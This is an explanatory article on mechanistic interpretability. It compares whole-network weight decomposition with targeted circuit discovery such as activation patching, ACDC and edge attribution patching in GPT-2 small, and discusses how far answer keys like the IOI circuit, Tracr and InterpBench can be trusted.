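# Whole-network decomposition and targeted circuit discovery compared on tasks with known circuits

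## The two approaches and the question between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers analyse the network's weights, which are fixed after training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. They have two broad ways of finding the parts behind a behaviour. In targeted circuit discovery, they start from one task and search for the parts that matter to it. In whole-network decomposition, they split the network into simple pieces before choosing a task, then identify which pieces the task uses.

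Comparing the two approaches requires a behaviour whose inner workings researchers have already mapped. The usual choice is a simple grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

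Each input token starts as a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream.

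The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately). Attention heads move information between positions by taking it from an earlier token's stream and adding it to the current token's stream. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and its value and output matrices determine what the head carries across. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

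An attention or MLP block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which picks out some directions in the vector and ignores others. The block "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. GPT-2 small has 72 of these matrices, with four for attention and two for the MLP in each of its 12 layers.

### One prompt and its corrupted counterpart

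The task is indirect-object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does it, using prompts like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. To measure how strongly the model prefers it, Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names.

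Most targeted methods also need a corrupted prompt for contrast. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make theirs by changing a single name:

> When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

Now the answer is "John", and the logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John") should turn negative. The grammar and length are the same, so any difference inside the model must come from which name is repeated.

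Comparing these two prompts cannot, however, identify a part that behaves identically on both, such as one that detects only that some name has occurred twice. Finding that part requires a corrupted prompt with no repeated name ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"), which is why Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several more corruptions of the same sentence, each of which traces a different property. So what a targeted search finds depends partly on which corrupted prompt the researcher chooses beforehand.

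### Ablations, circuits and edges

Here, a component is any part of the network that a method can keep or remove, such as a head, an MLP, or something much smaller. Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, so they instead set each output to its average over the three-name sentences. This removes information that varies between sentences (which name a head is passing on) but keeps what is constant (that it is passing on a name). A third option is to replace the output with the component's output on another input.

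A circuit is a subset of components that a researcher keeps while ablating the rest. If the kept subset still does the task about as well as the full model, the circuit is faithful. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI that uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and retains 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left all the MLPs running, so the circuit only specifies which attention heads matter.

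Circuits can also be described more finely than by whole heads, using the edges between components. An edge is the connection through which one component's output reaches another. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a late head contains a separate term for every earlier head, and each term corresponds to an edge. Ablating the edge from head A to head B changes what B receives from A but leaves A's output intact for everything else. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that two circuits can have the same components but different edges, which a list of heads would not show. Their edge-level version of the published IOI circuit has 963 edges.

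### The same prompt under both procedures

The simplest form of targeted discovery ranks heads. One runs the original prompt and stores the output of every head, then runs the corrupted prompt and notes the logit difference. Then one runs the corrupted prompt again with a single head's output overwritten by its stored value, and repeats this for each of the 144 heads. This is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda score each head by how much of the lost performance it brings back:

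(patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and patching a head raises the second to −1.4, that head scores 2.1/7, or 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that the head alone restores the behaviour completely. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Faster and finer-grained algorithms exist, but they also start from a task, usually a pair of prompts, and a number to track. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, call supplying the pair the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely to a few stock tasks.

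Whole-network decomposition begins without the prompt. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small using two billion tokens of ordinary web text, with no labels from the IOI circuit. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which is about the simplest thing a matrix can be. It consists of two vectors, *v* and *u*. Given an input *x*, it measures how far *x* points along *v* and writes that amount of *u*:

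output = (*v* · *x*) *u*

So each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. Cao and colleagues gave each matrix 6,144 pieces (442,368 in total), although 768 would be enough to write out any one of these matrices exactly. Only 32 pieces per matrix, about half of one percent, are active on average at any token, and training pushes them to reproduce the output of the whole matrix.

Cao and colleagues first used the IOI prompt at this stage. They labelled pieces by the tokens on which they are active, and ranked the connections between pieces by how closely the direction one piece writes aligns with the direction another reads. They also tested some pieces by deleting them from the weights. In one head they found a query piece that is active on names and a key piece that is active on tokens following names, and deleting the pair suppressed the head's attention pattern on the IOI sentence.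 This is a nice result, but they present their findings head by head, under the labels that Wang and colleagues had already given those heads. The training did not use the known answer, but their interpretation of the pieces relied on it, and a mechanism is easier to find where one already expects it.

Other decompositions use different methods to determine whether a piece is in use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits 24 matrices of a four-layer language model into 38,912 rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A second network, trained alongside the decomposition, gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token. Roughly 10,000 subcomponents ended up doing anything, and 205 are needed at a typical token. Because the method removes parts of the weights rather than overwriting activations, it does not require choosing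 zero, an average or the activation from another input as a replacement. It also identifies which subcomponents matter at each token, whereas a typical targeted search gives one circuit for a whole set of prompts.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, distinguish the two approaches by their supervision. Circuit discovery is supervised because the researcher defines the task in advance, whereas decomposition is unsupervised and the researcher has to infer the task from the recovered pieces. Their own method falls between the two because the user picks the inputs to explain but supplies no measure of success.

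The deeper disagreement is over what the parts of a network are. Ranking heads assumes that a head is a sensible unit. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the form of parameter decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues later developed, argues that mechanisms do not in general map neatly onto heads, neurons or layers. The later work gives this some support, since its attention subcomponents typically span several heads. If GPT-2 small also works that way, a list of heads describes the IOI mechanism imprecisely. If it does not, analyzing 442,368 pieces is a lot of extra work to identify the same heads.

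### Recall, precision and the need for a known answer

Suppose someone already knows the right circuit for a task. Two numbers then describe how well a method did:

- Reference circuit: heads A, B, C and D. The method returns A, B and E.
- Recall, the share of the reference circuit that the method found: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- Precision, the share of the method's output that belongs to the reference circuit: 2 of 3, or 67%.

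Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A method that returns all 144 heads of GPT-2 small has perfect recall on the IOI circuit but a precision of 18%. Even so, papers often report recall by itself. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which introduces a discovery method of the same name, compares methods by the percentage of the IOI circuit they recover when allowed 50, 100, 150 or 200 components. Taking more components from the same ranking can raise this percentage but never lower it.

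The comparison between the two approaches comes down to three questions:

- Which components does each approach miss that the other finds?
- Which gives the clearer explanation of what the found components do?
- How should anyone score recall and precision when one method returns heads and the other returns fragments of matrices?

Even the simple head ranking above can miss parts of a circuit. Every head Zhang and Nanda detected belonged to the published circuit, but by logit difference they found only one of its three main "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output. Redundancy makes this problem worse. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the job. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that decomposition may also miss redundant mechanisms, since a fraction of them can be enough to recreate the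 behaviour.

A method can find a circuit that preserves the behaviour without having found the right parts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds that three heads of GPT-2 small are enough to pass its threshold of 0.9 on IOI, while the published circuit has 26. More than one circuit can also work for the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation.

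The faithfulness score is also unreliable for comparing circuits. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods and checked which circuit in each pair agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that agreed less often had the higher faithfulness score.

Testing either method therefore requires an answer that does not come from that method. Researchers can build a small network around a computation they already know, or they can use a circuit that somebody has traced by hand in a real model, as with IOI. The built-in answer is more reliable, but the networks are toys or close to it. The IOI circuit belongs to a real language model, but Wang and colleagues found it by patching heads and described it as a list of heads, which somewhat favors targeted discovery.

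## Tasks with known circuits and how far their answer keys can be trusted

When researchers trace a reference circuit, or answer key, by hand, as they did for IOI, it is only their best account of the model. They can instead build a known circuit into a model in two ways. They can compile a program into a transformer's weights, which makes the key exact but produces weights that look nothing like those from training. Or they can train a small transformer to contain a chosen circuit, which is a compromise between exactness and realism.

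### How Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI computation in GPT-2 small as three steps: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that leaves "Mary". Seven classes of attention heads carry out these steps. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

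| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | the name before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
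| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | the same, with the sign reversed |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | a name, mainly when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using a technique they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, whereas path patching changes only what the head sends directly to a chosen receiver. It freezes every other head so that the effect cannot travel through a third one. The replacement values come from the sentence with three unrelated names.

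Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 with the logits as the receiver sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads, the name movers, had an average attention probability of 0.59 on the correct name. When the team passed name tokens directly through a name mover's value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

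Next they took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads (the S is for "subject"). Patching all four moves the name movers' attention from "Mary" back towards the first "John". These heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate the signals, the team patched in outputs from sentences with other names or a different name order. A simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7%:

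logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each signal equals 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the token signal is 0 when the name is random. So the position of "John" matters more than twice as much as the name itself, and inverting both signals makes the model answer "John".

Wang and colleagues traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. They traced the same heads' keys to three more heads with fuzzier attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which they put in the same two classes. The induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads. Finally, they repeated the first experiment with all three name movers ablated, to identify the heads that take over their function. They kept as backups the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary, and the eight heads make up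 almost a third of the answer key.

### Their own three checks

Faithfulness was the easiest check to pass. The full circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's. A smaller version with 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the early heads, has a gap of only 0.1. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't justify including the other 13 heads.

The completeness check removes the same set of heads, *K*, from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, and compares the average logit differences *F* that remain:

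|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every *K*. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. A greedy search, which adds heads to *K* one at a time, choosing whichever changes the result most, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what was missing.

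A head passes the minimality test if, for some set *K* of other heads in the circuit, removing the head along with *K* changes the score compared with removing *K* alone. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed, moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41. Recall calculated by counting heads gives each of these two the same weight as head 9.9.

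The MLPs, which stay active when the circuit is tested, are a larger gap in the account. Ablating any single MLP after the first does little harm, but ablating all of these together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers "John".

### Greater-Than and Docstring

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used other hand-traced circuits as test cases for their search algorithm, ACDC. It works back from the output and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions.

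Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model should continue with a number above 17. Early components respond to the "17", attention heads in the middle layers attend to it, and MLPs in the late layers raise the logits of later years. Unlike the IOI circuit, this one includes MLPs. Turning the description into a list of edges took some judgment. A literal reading would have connected every earlier component to the middle heads' queries, and those edges would have made up more than half of the answer key. Conmy and colleagues connected only the early MLPs, which gave 262 edges.

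The docstring task is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak traced its circuit in a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. They proposed eight heads and suggested which connections mattered, but they had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues later built a 37-edge version of this circuit. This version could not do the task, with a logit difference of −1.6 compared with 0.48 for the full model. ACDC found a 258-edge circuit that reached 0.58.

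On Docstring, the reference circuit performs the task worse than one of the circuits it is used to grade. Two of its eight heads also turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and ACDC found another head, 1.0, that Heimersheim and Janiak had added only later to improve performance.

### Circuits compiled from programs

One way to avoid this uncertainty is to write the circuit first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation, which changes the value at each position separately, becomes an MLP. A "select" operation marks which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values there. Together they become an attention head.

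Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x the output should be 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model does this as follows:

1. The first attention layer does nothing.
2. The first MLP writes a 1 at every "x" and a 0 elsewhere.
3. The second attention layer averages those values over all positions up to the current one.
4. The second MLP does nothing.

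The idle layers are there because the architecture always alternates attention and MLPs. The compiler also reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable in the program. This model's stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two computed variables. The answer key can therefore show exactly what each component computes, and it lists every component the computation uses and no others.

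However, compiled models differ from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero and that none of its features are in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues also had to leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before each block. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled models often have more layers than they need and use only hard attention, in which each head selects certain tokens and gives the rest no weight.

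These differences can change which method looks best. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two compiled models, one for the fraction task and one that reverses a list. It recovered both circuits perfectly when ablated edges were set to zero, but did poorly when they were set to values from a corrupted input, which usually work better in language models. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with corrupted values and 0.54 with zeros, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Zero is probably what an unused component in a compiled model outputs, whereas parts of GPT-2 small seem to rely on each other's average output. Someone who tuned ACDC on compiled models alone would have chosen the wrong setting for GPT-2.

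### Models trained around a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to combine known circuits with more natural weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Each begins as an ordinary untrained network with up to four heads per layer, although Tracr usually needs only one or two. The researchers assign every part of the target circuit to a randomly chosen head, or to the MLP, in the matching layer. The spare heads stay outside the circuit.

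Training then combines three goals:

- **Matching the circuit.** Take two inputs, run the target circuit on the first, and replace one part's value with its value on the second. Make the same swap in the network at the assigned head. The two outputs should agree.
- **Keeping everything else out.** Make the same kind of swap at a head that has no role in the circuit. The output should stay correct for the first input.
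- **Doing the task.** With no swaps, the network should give the right answer.

The first and third goals come from an earlier method, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the second because training with the earlier method can succeed even when the answer key is wrong. Suppose the target computes 3*x* + 2 and only one of the network's three nodes belongs to the circuit. The network can respond correctly to every swap at that node while the other two still affect the output. With the second goal added, they trained their 16 main models until the models passed 100% of both kinds of swap on held-out data.

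The weights of the resulting models are much closer in distribution to those of a normally trained transformer. Comparing the models under ablation is more useful, because discovery methods rely on ablation. For 11 tasks, the researchers ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and ablated whatever it rejected. On every task, the InterpBench model's accuracy followed the naturally trained model's accuracy more closely than the compiled model's did.

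InterpBench's guarantee is narrower than Tracr's because it covers only inputs from the task, and heads outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output. Each model also does a single task, so it has too few features for superposition to appear, and in that respect InterpBench is no more realistic than Tracr. The IOI model has 6 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, compared with 12 and 768 in GPT-2 small. Its circuit has only three steps (duplicate token, S-inhibition, name mover), each taking up an entire layer. It has no backup or negative heads, which are among the hardest parts of GPT-2 small's circuit to find.

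### Extra edges and missing ones

Conmy and colleagues warned that the hand-traced keys in their own benchmark probably include extraneous edges and miss more important ones. Later tests bear out the first part. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the benchmark circuits through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
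- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers had added themselves.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three, and the Docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI edges and about half of the Greater-Than edges with little loss of faithfulness.

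Some of this padding was added after the circuits were traced, when other researchers converted them into edges. Wang and colleagues listed heads and the links between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the class it feeds, then added all the links between those heads and the MLPs. This produced 1,041 edges, though nobody had shown that each one mattered. Other researchers have translated the same circuit into different numbers of edges.

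It is harder to show that a key is missing parts. When Conmy and colleagues lowered ACDC's threshold on IOI, it returned 443 edges, including some for the negative name movers. It also returned heads that are not in the key, such as 9.2 and 11.11, which therefore count as false positives. Some of them may be real omissions, because the key's circuit did badly under the greedy completeness search.

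The IOI key still has some value. Shi and colleagues found it significantly more faithful than random circuits of up to 90% of the model's size. Geng and colleagues found that the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 99% of unseen prompts, similar to the 97% to 100% they measured for ten InterpBench circuits. This is consistent with the failed equivalence test, because a circuit can choose the right name every time but by a smaller margin than the model.

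### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

A stronger test is to change the prompt so that a model following the three steps should fail. Wang and colleagues tested the full model this way by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, so that both names are duplicated and removing duplicates no longer singles out the correct one. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead did not raise the error rate. This is decent evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

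Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, and in a harder version they added another sentence about Mary. By the three-step account, the circuit should have failed. Instead it beat the full model:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
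|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The reason turned out to be the ablation. On the original prompts, only the second "John" has an important path into the duplicate-token heads, so the circuit keeps that path and ablates the corresponding paths from other tokens. On the new prompts, this blocks the path from the repeated "Mary", so the heads mark only "John" as a duplicate, which happens to be the right name to mark. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about evenly between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John".

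Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again on the altered prompts, using the same path patching as Wang and colleagues. They found the same 26 heads, and the only additions were 10 edges for each extra "Mary". Adding these edges brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% or 78% of the model's. So the list of heads carries over to the altered prompts, but the list of edges is specific to one sentence format. The agreement on heads would be more convincing if a different technique had produced it.

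### What happened when agents were graded against published circuits

An answer key can also include labels for what each component does, and these labels have problems too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran its own experiments on the heads and MLPs of six published circuits and explained their roles. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each explanation matched the published one.

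Some of the mismatches came from the published labels. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, another small language model, a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of general text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Several heads in a circuit for tracking objects in boxes also did not consistently behave as their published description says.

The IOI key is also weakened by being well known. Claude could list the circuit's heads and their roles without seeing any experimental results. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit, so it was compromised too. To see how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled values into the experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, then dropped substantially. The drop shows that the system did use the results, but memory could partly explain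 why accuracy held up until then. The same concern applies to a decomposition of GPT-2 small if a language model labels the pieces.

Haklay and colleagues also provide some evidence for the IOI classes. They swapped weights between pairs of heads in the circuit and measured how much the model's output changed, reasoning that heads with the same job should be interchangeable. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much closer heads were to their own group than to others. The published classes scored 0.21 and random groupings scored −0.28. The published classes' score is modest, but they seem to reflect something in the model.

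### Why hand-traced keys favour targeted methods

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate the patching that researchers already did by hand, and they ran it on IOI with the same kind of three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues had used. Manual patching and ACDC therefore tend to miss the same components, such as one that has little effect when patched alone, perhaps because others can compensate for it. Omitting such a component doesn't lower ACDC's score, but a decomposition that finds it loses precision because it isn't in the hand-traced answer key.

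The key's units also make decompositions hard to score. In GPT-2 small, a subcomponent might lie partly in name mover 9.9 and partly in a head outside the circuit, as attention subcomponents typically span several heads in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The list of 26 heads doesn't settle whether such a subcomponent is a hit or a false positive. The list contains no MLPs, and the edge version is little better for scoring them because it includes every link between an MLP and a circuit head. A decomposition that picked out the few MLP pieces that matter for IOI would get no credit for its selectivity under either version.

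Synthetic answer keys do not depend on patching, but they can still be biased toward heads. InterpBench assigns each step of a circuit to whole heads, MLPs or layers, and its training penalizes the model for doing any of that computation elsewhere. This removes mechanisms spread across circuit and non-circuit heads. The training also does not determine how the weights inside a head divide the work, so there is no answer key for components smaller than a head.

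Tracr does better here because the compiler sets every weight and gives each variable its own directions. Conmy and colleagues could run ACDC on individual neurons in the fraction model, and it returned no unused neurons. Researchers could check a rank-one decomposition in similar detail, as they already do with decompositions of toy models whose structure they know. But the variables in a compiled model are already separated, so success there is weak evidence that a method can separate overlapping features, which GPT-2 small probably has.

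## How targeted circuit discovery works and what it recovers

Every targeted method measures or estimates how much a model's output on one task depends on a given component. The direct way is to intervene on each component and measure the change in output, which takes at least one model run per component. That is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but slow for its roughly 32,000 edges. Most newer methods therefore estimate the effect of the intervention instead. In a recent comparison on IOI, the best of these methods ranked 10 of the 15 heads in an answer key among their top 15.

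### Patching heads and paths

Activation patching tests a component with three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). The first two store the model's activations on each of two prompts, and the third reruns one prompt with the component's activation replaced by its value from the other. Only the third pass has to be repeated for each component, so testing all 144 heads takes 146 passes per pair of prompts.

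The third pass can go in either direction. Denoising puts an original activation into the corrupted run to see whether the component can restore the behaviour, as in Zhang and Nanda's head ranking. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the original run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two methods can give different results. If the behaviour requires both head A and head B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either head is enough on its own, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect.

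The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much as the direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares two corruptions on IOI. Induction head 5.5 has the second-largest effect in the model with the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used. When the corruption instead replaces one name with the other, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. This second corruption still repeats a name, so duplicate detection stays active.

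Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit, needs a fourth pass. After storing activations for both prompts, the researcher runs the original prompt with the sending head's output corrupted and every other head frozen, and records the input to the receiving head. In the fourth pass, the researcher runs the original prompt and replaces only that input with the recorded value. Wang and colleagues had to decide at every stage which receivers to examine next.

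### ACDC's backward sweep

ACDC automates that search. Conmy and colleagues represent the model as a graph of components and edges, start with every edge intact, and work from the output back to the input:

1. Take the next component, beginning with the output.
2. Cut one of its incoming edges temporarily, by feeding it the source's activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with the full model's. If the mismatch has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
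4. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

The mismatch is a KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. ACDC deletes an edge if

KL(full model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ circuit with the edge) < τ

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions still in place, so the result can depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where it did. If two edges have the same effect, ACDC can delete the first with almost no change in the model's output, and the second then looks essential.

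ACDC's best-known result, from 2023, is on Greater-Than. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which human researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit, so recall by component type is 100%. Measured by edge against the 262-edge version of the answer key, precision is also 100%, but recall is only 26%. Similarly, one ACDC run on IOI returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

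ACDC in these runs was precise but left a lot out, including the negative name movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so removing them improves the score when the search optimises for logit difference. Conmy and colleagues recovered none of them with that objective. KL divergence penalises any change in the predictions, including an improvement, but even with this metric the negative heads appeared only at very low thresholds.

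### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs about one forward pass for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores all the edges with a single forward and backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which give the change in the metric for a tiny change in each number inside the model. Because the residual stream is a sum, corrupting the edge from component *u* to component *v* shifts *v*'s input by the difference between *u*'s two outputs. EAP multiplies that shift by the gradient at *v*'s input:

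score(*u* → *v*) = (*u*'s original output − *u*'s corrupted output) · (gradient of the metric at *v*'s input)

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is fast because one backward pass supplies the gradient at every component's input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed it at 1.6 seconds for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

The score is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the metric's slope at the original prompt stays the same all the way to the corrupted one. The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes. Suppose a head's output *x* later passes through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−*x*). On the original prompt *x* is 4 and the function gives 0.98. On the corrupted prompt *x* is −1 and it gives 0.27, so the true drop is 0.71. But the curve is almost flat at 4, with a slope of 0.018, so the estimated drop is 5 × 0.018, or 0.09. This makes the head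 look about an eighth as important as it is. Attention can flatten out in the same way. Once one token has nearly all of a head's attention, small changes to the attention scores have little effect, but a large change can redirect the head completely.

EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, reduces the problem by taking the gradient at *m* evenly spaced points between the corrupted and original activations and using the average:

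score(*u* → *v*) = (*u*'s original output − *u*'s corrupted output) · (average gradient over the *m* points)

With five points, the estimate in the example rises from 0.09 to 0.61. Another variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the two activations with a path that adapts to the model, and it takes roughly twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

A gradient of exactly zero causes a more basic failure, as Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. The KL divergence that ACDC uses, for example, is at its minimum before the model is changed, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Researchers using EAP usually track the logit difference instead.

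EAP-IG also moves all the components along their paths together. This saves computation, but it mixes each component's own effect with its interactions with the others. The alternative, moving one head at a time, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, with ten points per head. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task.

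### Head 4.11 and the second-order correction

Zhang and Wang looked for the source of the first-order error and for a cheaper way to fix it. Let *M* be the metric, *a* a component's activation on one prompt, and δ the change that patching makes to it. Then:

- true effect = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)
- first-order estimate = ∇*M* · δ
- error = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + a smaller remainder

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. The main part of the error therefore comes from curvature along the direction of the patch.

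Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than from the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. In the example above, the S-shaped function sits downstream of the head. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they corrected the estimates using only the component's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

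Their correction adds ½ δᵀ*H*δ to the estimate. A second backward pass computes the product of *H* and δ directly, so *H*, which would be enormous, never has to be written out. In the S-curve example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.09 to 0.30, still well short of 0.71. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and correcting each gives 0.77, which is much closer.

The same thing happens in real models. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true scores:

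| Model and task | First-order | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

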